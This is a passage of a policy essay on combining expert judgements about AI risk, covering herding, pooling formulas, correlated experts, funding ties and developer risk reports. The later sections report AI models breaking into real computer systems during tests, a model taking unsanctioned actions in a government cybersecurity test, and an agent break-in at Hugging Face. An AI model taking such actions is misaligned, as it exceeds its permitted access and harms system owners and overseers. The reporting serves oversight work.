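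For AI, the missing view may be the reassuring one. The UN panel's executive summary included catastrophic risk but left out the sceptics. Both cases fit a broader version of the critique, that consensus tends to remove whatever the drafters find least persuasive or hardest to agree on. In 2007 that was collapsing ice sheets, and in 2026 it may have been doubts about whether AI could escape human control.

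### Following earlier votes

Disagreement can also disappear before drafting begins, if members change their answers after hearing others. Economists call this herding, and it can harm the group even when it is rational for each member.

Suppose the 11 members of a panel vote in turn on a yes-or-no question where both answers seem equally likely at the start, and each member's private judgement is right 80% of the time. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes even if they privately favour no, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after that should also vote yes. If the first two split, the next two are in the same position as the first pair. The panel will reach the wrong answer about 6% of the time, usually unanimously. If all 11 voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time.

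The best evidence on real panels comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. Until 2007, their members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member asked to vote first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since 2007, members have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards.

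Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to analyse 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. Their statistical model suggests that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that these led members to vote against their own judgement in about 9% of sequential votes. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones (55% against 38%). That matters for a new body like the UN panel, whose members first met in March 2026.

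A smaller study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, examined an FDA panel on heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what we would expect from simple herding. But the study included only meetings where somebody dissented, so it left out any meeting where everyone had followed the first speaker.

The change in voting may also have improved the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analysed transcripts of 563 FDA meetings on drugs and medical devices. After the change, members covered more varied topics, shared speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to each other. This broader discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes. The discussion probably broadened because members could no longer wait to see how colleagues voted, so they had to find out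 beforehand what those colleagues knew.

Recommendations also seem to have become more accurate. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share that later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons fell from 8.6% before the change to 3.4% after it. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, the share that later received that warning fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Only the fall in new warnings was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for newer drugs having had less time to show problems. All the committees changed at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules then.

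Herding matters more because officials seem to pay attention to the margin of a vote. The FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. Some of that gap must exist because unanimous votes tend to come from easier cases, but a committee that turns a 9–2 split into 11–0 by herding probably gains unearned influence.

These figures do not apply directly to AI panels, which mostly negotiate text instead of voting. But a chair who opens a meeting with their own view and then goes round the table creates similar conditions. The drug-committee researchers advise groups to share information but withhold their verdicts until everyone has voted. An AI panel could do this by having members rate each disputed claim privately before anyone drafts the chapter.

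### Consensus or minority statements?

A minority statement is a published text in which panel members explain where and why they disagree with the main report. One argument against allowing them is that a minister with ten minutes needs a clear account, and 40 scientists carry more authority when they have settled their differences. Consensus also protects against fringe claims. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, and a right to dissent in every official report would have helped the companies.

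These are good reasons to insist on consensus where experts agree, for instance that criminals already use AI for fraud. They are much weaker reasons to insist on it for the probability of catastrophe. Even allowing for who declined to answer, AI Impacts' survey suggests that large groups of researchers put that probability on either side of 10%, and a text that satisfies both groups will be too vague to help the minister.

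Minority statements can make the main report clearer. If every member has to accept every sentence, one holdout can weaken the text. A member who can publish an objection has less reason to block the majority's wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for the UN, in which an advisory council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds majority, and the report would include notes of dissenting opinions.

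A scientific body can publish a dissent without losing its main message. In 2018, Britain's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants estimated that air pollution had an effect equivalent to 28,000 to 36,000 deaths a year. The same report included the objections of a few members who thought the evidence was too weak for part of the calculation, but ministers and newspapers could still quote the estimate.

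A panel can manage the problem of fringe dissent by publishing how many members support each position. A statement from one of 40 members then looks very different from one signed by 12. Dissenters should also have to cite their evidence and state what would change their minds, so that readers can separate a dispute over facts from one over values.

Unlike private ratings, signed statements reveal only the disagreement that members are willing to put their names to, and a scientist who hopes for reappointment may prefer to stay quiet. A panel that publishes anonymous ratings alongside signed reasons would reveal more of the disagreement. It should also give chapter writers the right to dissent. Under the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report*, a government's nominee can add a footnote, but a writer, even one who knows the disputed research best, has to persuade the chair.

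## How can many judgements be combined without hiding the spread?

When panel members rate a disputed risk privately, the panel's staff receive many numbers, but the minister usually wants one. Pooling uses a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. Suppose six experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and four put it at 30%. The mean is 12.6%, the median is 1%, and a third common formula, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 4.3%. A government that restricts models at a risk of 5% or more would restrict this one if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two.

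### What each formula assumes

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 30% is 3 to 7. Multiplying the ten experts' odds together and taking the tenth root gives odds of 0.045, or a probability of 4.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, a move from 1% down to 0.1% counts for about as much as a move from 1% up to 10%.

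The three formulas react very differently when one expert changes their answer:

| Ten answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 1%, four at 30% | 12.6% | 1% | 4.3% |
| One expert drops from 1% to one in a million | 12.5% | 1% | 1.8% |
| One expert rises from 30% to 90% | 18.6% | 1% | 5.8% |
| One expert moves from 1% to 30% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 6.2% |

The geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain that nothing will happen. A single answer of exactly 0% would make it zero whatever the other answers were, and at least one in 20 of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave that answer. The arithmetic mean is most sensitive to high estimates. The median ignores both extremes, but it can jump when two camps are almost equal in size.

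The right formula depends on why the experts differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each common formula gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when each expert has given the right figure for one of several possible cases and the share of experts assuming each case matches its probability. Suppose the risk is 30% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow, and four experts out of ten assume rapid progress while the other six assume slow progress. The mean of their figures is 12.6%, which is correct if rapid progress has a 40% chance. If it has a 10% chance, the correct figure is 3.9%.

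The geometric mean of odds is correct when the experts are all repeating the same evidence, or when two experts with independent evidence both exaggerate by doubling their log odds. Neither condition describes a panel split between 1% and 30% very well. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean, using the case of one expert at 1%, another at 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. In that case the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

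*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median of experts' first estimates to limit the effect of outliers. This is sensible if the outliers are probably mistakes, such as 30 typed instead of 0.3, but a poor choice if they come from experts who have seen something the others haven't.

A fourth rule multiplies the experts' odds without taking a root, which suits independent evidence. If two experts both start at 50% and separate evidence moves each to 80%, the correct combined figure is 94%. For the ten experts, the rule gives a combined risk of about one in 28 trillion if they all started at 50%. If they all started at 1%, so that six found nothing new and four each found independent evidence of danger, it gives 99.997%. Experts on AI risk mostly read the same papers, so neither figure is trustworthy.

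Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two reports, the mean, the geometric mean and the multiplied odds always fall on the same side of 50%. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions at that threshold therefore cannot distinguish between these rules. They can disagree at lower thresholds, which matter here because few governments would wait for a 50% chance of catastrophe before acting.

### Why the distribution has to come too

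None of the ten experts believes the risk is 12.6% or 4.3%, and the split between them matters for the minister's next step. Asking the experts again is unlikely to change much when they all agree, but finding out why they are split six to four could move the estimate most of the way to 1% or 30%, so it may be worth paying for a study before deciding. The minister can't see this option from a pooled figure alone.

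The same problem arises when experts give ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2062. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2044 to 2046, a period that both consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls averaging ranges in this way a common and rather severe mistake. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps both peaks.

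A US public health study shows how much the method of combining judgements can matter. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, while the middle of their combined probability distributions was close to the true answer, 200.

Even a combined distribution doesn't show whether experts are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. The average chance of catastrophe is 20% if every expert says 20%, but also if one expert in five is certain of catastrophe and the rest are certain it won't happen. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for a distribution across severity levels because choosing a single level would have hidden that expert's own uncertainty. To show disagreement as well, a report needs to include a plot of the individual answers, for example with one dot per expert.

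### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

A pool of 40 experts is far more reliable than a pool of four only if the 40 make different mistakes. When one expert reads a study too pessimistically and another too optimistically, averaging cancels some of the error. But if all 40 trained in the same few departments, work for similar employers and rely on the same published model tests, a flaw in those tests pushes every answer in the same direction.

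Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 when the errors are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. Let s be the typical size of one expert's error. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The part with n in it shrinks as the panel grows, but the r on its own does not. An average of m independent experts would have a variance of s²/m, and setting the two equal gives

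m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 40 experts and r = 0.3, m is 40/12.7, or just over three. If each expert is typically wrong by 10 points, the average of 40 independent experts would be off by about 1.6 points, and the average of these 40 by about 5.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to language models acting as judges, notes that m can never exceed 1/r, so recruiting more of the same people barely helps. Even 4,000 such experts would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

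Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on how much a decision-maker can learn from dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low". Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an example in which 12 evaluators have such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9. The panel protects against bias only as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts their random error to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts are more consistent than one evaluator's but almost as biased.

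*Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) checked whether estimates from real expert panels fell above or below known true values. The average correlation in the direction of the errors was 0.55 among eight experts on the spread of material from nuclear accidents, and 0.32 among five Dutch property investment managers. By the formula, the eight experts are worth about 1.6 independent experts and the five managers about 2.2. These conversions are rough because the correlations don't account for the size of the errors.

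Kallen and Cooke could reject the independence of the experts in only about half of their panels. That may partly reflect a lack of data, since the panels where they could not reject it tended to have answered fewer questions.

Panels of language models do no better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole test. This is a reason for caution about replacing an expert panel with simulated experts.

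Nobody can measure r for the risk of human extinction, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. An official can only look at likely causes of correlated errors, such as shared supervisors, employers, funders and data. But the formula is still useful for choosing a panel. Suppose the 40 experts come from four traditions, ten from each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. Each group is worth 2.7 independent experts, so the panel is worth nearly 11 instead of three. In practice the groups would share some evidence, so the gain would be smaller.

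All this applies to the accuracy of the combined judgement. If the minister wants to know how many experts hold a view, 40 experts count as 40, however similar their education.

### Answering in rounds

A Delphi study is designed to let experts learn from each other without copying each other. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to work published in 1963 and lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Participants give reasons as well as numbers, and anonymity makes it harder for a junior researcher to defer to a famous one.

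The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies to AI, adds a discussion. Each expert studies a model of how the harm would come about and privately estimates its parameters, giving written reasons. The organisers then steer the discussion towards the points where the estimates differ most. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and nobody has to agree or change their mind.

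Experts' answers may converge because they cleared up a misunderstanding or heard a good argument, or because they moved towards the crowd. Suppose the six experts at 1% and the four at 30% see the group's mean and each move halfway towards it, with no new evidence. Their answers become 6.8% and 21.3%. The mean stays at 12.6%, but the median rises from 1% to 6.8% and the geometric mean of odds from 4.3% to 11%. The gap between the camps halves, so the panel looks much more united than before.

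Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds to save them work. This may also have discouraged people from drifting towards the group, but also from making useful revisions. A simpler safeguard is to publish the first-round and final distributions side by side, with the reasons people gave for moving. Convergence is more believable if most of those who moved cite a particular argument than if they cite the histogram.

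Organisers can also ask better questions instead of repeating the same one. According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), a rule that uses only the experts' forecasts does badly in the worst case, where pooling many forecasts is only a constant factor better than picking one at random. This is because the rule cannot distinguish shared information from private information. In one of the paper's settings, where the experts have a signal in common, a single extra question is enough to combine everything they know optimally. An AI panel could at least ask its members which evidence they relied on and which of it is unpublished.

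### Pushing a pooled forecast towards the extremes

Forecasters often adjust a pooled probability by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why this tends to help. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. The other is that sensible forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. If several of them do this and each has seen a different part, the group has grounds for more confidence than any one member.

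The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the ten experts' pooled risk of 4.3% falls to just under 1%. But this treats 50% as the neutral starting point. If all the experts began at 1% and four of them found reasons for worry, the adjustment should push the estimate further from 1%. The same power of 1.5 then gives 8.7%. So the correction can cut the estimate to less than a quarter or double it, depending on where the experts started, and they probably couldn't agree on a starting point for AI catastrophe.

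The evidence for extremising comes from questions whose answers became known, such as those about geopolitical events. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, within its model, that a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm whenever the forecasters differ in how much they know. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is more sceptical because the analyst has to choose the power. An analyst with past results can look for the power that would have worked best, but an unprecedented event has no past results to fit it to.

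The case for extremising also weakens as experts share more information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that a decision-maker may then need to make the pooled forecast less extreme, and notes that extremising does little for teams of superforecasters who already share what they know. Experts on AI risk rely on much of the same public literature, and after three rounds of a Delphi study they have also read each other's reasons, so a government should use their pooled figure without adjusting it.

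### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

The formulas so far treat every expert alike. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Alongside the main questions, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

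These values divide the possible answers into four bins. For an expert who judges their own uncertainty well, the truth should land in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. If the truth lands in bin k with frequency sₖ over N questions, and the expected frequency is pₖ, the analyst calculates

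T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and looks up how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. That probability is the expert's accuracy score. On 20 questions, an expert whose bins hold 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values scores a perfect 1. One who is somewhat overconfident, with 3, 7, 7 and 3, scores about 0.10, and one with five in each bin scores about 0.0001.

The analyst sets each expert's weight by multiplying this accuracy score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

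The method has a better record than most ways of combining judgement, though Cooke is an author of much of the research. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy. When the researchers set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions and tested those weights on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

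They also checked whether the differences between experts were due to chance by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of at least 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would have produced two or three such studies.

A government might get much of the benefit of performance weighting without testing its experts. A simple average of best guesses had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted method and 1.46 times that of a method that combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges instead of single numbers.

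The advantage of performance weights on unseen questions also came from narrower ranges. Their calibration was worse, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. For a question such as next year's beef inspections, a narrower range may be worth a modest loss of calibration. But a minister worried about catastrophe may prefer a range wide enough to include it.

Other researchers doubt that a short test can separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as weights based on test scores, or only slightly worse. It also cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas a typical test has 10 or 20 questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions,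 Cooke and colleagues dropped three questions at a time and recalculated the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%.

For AI, finding suitable test questions is the bigger obstacle. No test question resembles one about human extinction, so organisers would have to ask about things such as benchmark scores, the number of reported incidents or the cost of training a model. Someone who predicts those well understands the pace of progress, but may know little about whether an AI system could escape human control.

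An expert's errors on the available questions would also tend to be correlated. If AI advances faster than everyone expected, an expert will underestimate the benchmark scores, the revenue and the length of tasks that models can complete, all for the same reason. Calleo shows that the standard score then counts one surprise against an expert several times. In three social science studies with related questions, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strong dependence between questions, the standard score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to fail 5%. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

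Performance weighting can also hide the spread. In some of Cooke's studies, it gave all the weight to one expert. That might produce the best forecast, but a minister who saw only the result would learn nothing about what the other experts believed. Organisers who weight experts by test scores should also publish the unweighted answers.

### Correcting for unequal access

Weights can serve a different purpose, which is to make up for some experts having a better chance of being heard. If an expert had one chance in 40 of reaching the minister, their answer stands in for 40 people like them. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If y is again 1 for view A and 0 otherwise, and p is the expert's chance of a hearing, the corrected share is

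Σ(y/p) / Σ(1/p)

where both sums run over the people the minister heard.

In the invented country of 1,000 experts, each company expert had a 20% chance of being heard by the minister and each academic had a 2.5% chance. Each company expert the minister heard therefore gets a weight of 5, and each academic a weight of 40. The 32 company experts with view A count as 160 people, and the six academics who hold it count as 240. That is 400 of the 1,000 experts, so weighting corrects the 63% to the true figure of 40%.

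Even when the correction works, it has a drawback. Each academic now accounts for four percentage points of the result, so one with unusual views can shift it noticeably. With a different random draw of experts from each group, the corrected figure could easily be 16 points above or below the true one. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighted sampling in future for their Delphi panel, but any attempt to rebalance the panel would have the same problem. If its nine members from frontier companies had to represent a fifth of the field, each would count for more than 2% of the result. Weighting also cannot correct for a group that had no chance of being heard, because the sample includes nobody from that group.

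Now suppose the academics who hold view A get invited more often than their colleagues, perhaps because they write more newspaper articles. Of the 20 academics the minister hears, 12 hold view A instead of six. The uncorrected share is 44 out of 60, or 73%. An official who knows only where people work applies the same weights as before:

| | Heard | Of those, hold view A | Weight | People represented | Of those, hold view A |
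|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company experts | 40 | 32 | 5 | 200 | 160 |
| Academics | 20 | 12 | 40 | 800 | 480 |
| Total | 60 | 44 | | 1,000 | 640 |

The corrected figure is 64%, but the true figure is still 40%. Weighting by employer gives companies and universities their correct shares, but it cannot correct for selection based on opinion, and here it counts each of the 12 unrepresentative academics 40 times.

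Some weights would restore the 40% exactly, but to calculate them the official would have to know how many academics hold view A, which is what the exercise was supposed to find out. Of the 240 academics who hold view A, 12 got a hearing, or one in 20. Of the 560 who don't, eight did, or one in 70. Each academic heard would therefore need a weight of 20 if they hold view A and 70 if they don't.

Real surveys have the same problem. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, explains that most adjustments assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to respond whatever their answer would be, and that this is often untrue. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* warns that when the assumption fails in a large sample, an estimate can be wrong by 10 points while its reported margin of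 error is close to zero. It cites a study of online volunteer samples in which the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the bias. In the invented country, weighting by employer removes 28% of the error, reducing it from 33 points to 24.

More detailed weights would help if they tracked whatever made view A's supporters more visible. An official could weight academics by how often they appear in the press as well as by employer, if those figures existed for the whole field. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) develops corrections for cases where people's chance of being included depends on their answer, but these corrections need a separate random sample of the population to supply background information.

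A committee could also vary its invitations at random. *Countering non ignorable nonresponse in survey models with randomized response instruments* relies on this kind of variation, which changes who responds without changing what anyone thinks. The committee could send a random half of the academics on its list the usual invitation, and offer to pay the other half's travel costs and give them a choice of dates. If 60% of those who accept the usual invitation hold view A, but only 45% of the larger number who accept the better offer do, willingness to attend must be connected with opinion. The committee would have to plan this before inviting anyone, because a list of past witnesses doesn't allow this comparison.

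## How should governments treat experts with ties to AI developers?

The people who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for the company that built it. Some outsiders also know a lot, but many of them own shares in the company, depend on its grants or have signed its confidentiality agreements. A government loses this knowledge if it excludes all these people, but relying on them lets their interests influence its decisions.

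A rough calculation shows how much bias might be worth accepting. Suppose an outside expert's estimate of some risk is typically wrong by 15 percentage points, in either direction, because the expert hasn't seen the internal tests. An insider who has seen them is typically wrong by only 5 points, but also lowers every estimate by an amount the minister doesn't know. If this bias is 10 points, the insider's typical error is √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points, which is still smaller than the outsider's. The outsider is more accurate once the bias exceeds about 14 points. A simple average of the two estimates is more accurate than the outsider's alone until the bias passes 25 points.

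In practice, the insider's knowledge is hard to replace, because outsiders who all read the same published tests tend to make the same mistakes. If ten outsiders made unrelated errors, the minister could average their estimates, get within about 5 points of the right answer and manage without the insider.

### How common the ties are

Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main AI research conferences. They also cite a 2020 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. That measure counts a small award from years ago the same as a current job, so it overstates how many professors have a current conflict. Still,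 it suggests that a rule excluding anyone who had ever had a tie would leave few people to ask.

Publications do not always disclose their authors' ties to AI companies. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before committing to strong policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

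An official who had known about the five might have read the call for more evidence more sceptically, and should have had the chance to, though it is hard to say how much more sceptically. Fei-Fei Li, the World Labs co-founder among them, later co-led the working group behind the California report. The report supported disclosure and outside evaluation, which would be surprising if industry ties simply determined experts' views. Casper and colleagues chose the article as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often researchers leave out their ties.

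### Money from foundations and donors

Researchers who warn about AI have funders too. A safety researcher with a grant from a foundation that makes preventing AI catastrophe a main priority may find the grant harder to renew after concluding that the risk is small. The researcher therefore has a financial interest in the answer, much as a company scientist does, though usually with less money at stake.

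The two kinds of funding also overlap. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. The same donor can therefore benefit from a developer's success and pay for research into the dangers of its products.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of useful disclosure. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies. An organisation that disclosed only corporate funding could have reported zero. However, the combined 38% counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would exclude a gift from someone who had resigned the month before.

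A government could ask every adviser for the same funding figures, whether the money comes from a developer, its staff, its shareholders or a foundation that promotes a cause. A professor with free computing time from Google and a think tank with a safety grant would fill in the same form.

### What the medical evidence shows

Nobody has measured whether financial ties predict advice on frontier AI. Medicine is the nearest comparison because members of the FDA's advisory committees vote in public and declare their interests.

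Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict of interest, and only 1% stood aside. The link between conflicts and votes was weak. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes on particular drugs less favourable to the manufacturer, but would not have reversed any of the results.

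*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011 by type of financial tie. Members without ties voted for the manufacturer's position about 52% of the time. The rate was about 63% for members with ties only to that manufacturer, and about 84% for members who sat on its advisory board but not on a competitor's. Members with ties to both the manufacturer and its competitors showed no such leaning.

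These results are consistent with each other. On a committee of 12 people without ties, Pham-Kanter's figures imply an average of 6.2 favourable votes. Replacing three of them with members tied only to the manufacturer raises the average to 6.6, which will seldom change an outcome. If the three sit on the manufacturer's advisory board, the average rises to 7.2, enough to change some close votes. A government should therefore care more about what kind of tie an adviser has than about whether they have one.

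Companies may recruit doctors who already like their drugs, in which case the payments didn't change the doctors' opinions. This makes little difference to someone choosing a committee, because the votes tilt toward the company whether or not the payments caused it.

The reassuring result about members with several ties probably does not carry over to AI. A doctor who consults for two rival drug companies has little reason to favour one of them. But rival AI developers may all gain or all lose from a law requiring tests before release, so an adviser with ties to three of them could be more conflicted than an adviser with ties to one. A researcher with shares in a fast-growing developer may also have far more money at stake than a doctor with a consulting fee.

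### How private evidence gets out

Much of what governments learn about unreleased models starts with the developer's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through numbered claims, one of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and has a section on the limitations of that argument. The company removes some of the evidence before publication, so a minister who reads the public version can follow the argument but can't check all of it.

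METR read the internal version of that report for its October review. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An independent professor, however able, could not have reached that conclusion from the published text.

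Something similar happened with the report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Publicly, the company said the effect was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the episode, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

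In both cases the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version, which gives officials a reason to ask for the full text. It is a poor reason to trust Anthropic less than a developer that shows outsiders nothing, because nobody can compare that developer's public and private accounts.

Outside review can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff then found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, while assembling material to share with METR. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

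How much a reviewer sees depends on the engagement. For a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that were left out of the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its autumn work on research speed, METR got benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but it did not ask for or receive the models themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Joint exercises like this are especially useful to governments because they make it easier to notice when a developer withholds what its rivals have shared.

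A government's own institute can test a model and take the results to ministers without a company editing them. It may also see behaviour that the developer hasn't. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its cybersecurity tests. But the institute depends on developers' consent, as Anthropic showed when it refused to submit a later model.

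### When staff talk to outsiders

Reports, tests and reviews depend on employees willing to answer awkward questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

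The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can be monitored, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

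Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to punish a real leak, and confidential access would collapse if it couldn't. Either way, other employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't know which answers to an evaluator are safe to give, so the cautious choice is to say less. A written agreement between each developer and its evaluators, listing what staff may share and with whom, would remove much of that doubt.

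The law would give limited help in a case like this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, and the law doesn't cover an engineer in another department who sees something alarming.

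European protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive also protects contractors and, under certain conditions, people who go public. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers in any industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report security vulnerabilities or legal violations, including to members of Congress.

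Most of these laws work by compensating or reinstating people after a company has punished them. That may not reassure someone with valuable shares and a work visa. Contracts can also discourage former staff from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. A government that wants to hear from former staff could ban such clauses at almost no public expense.

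### What the remedies cost

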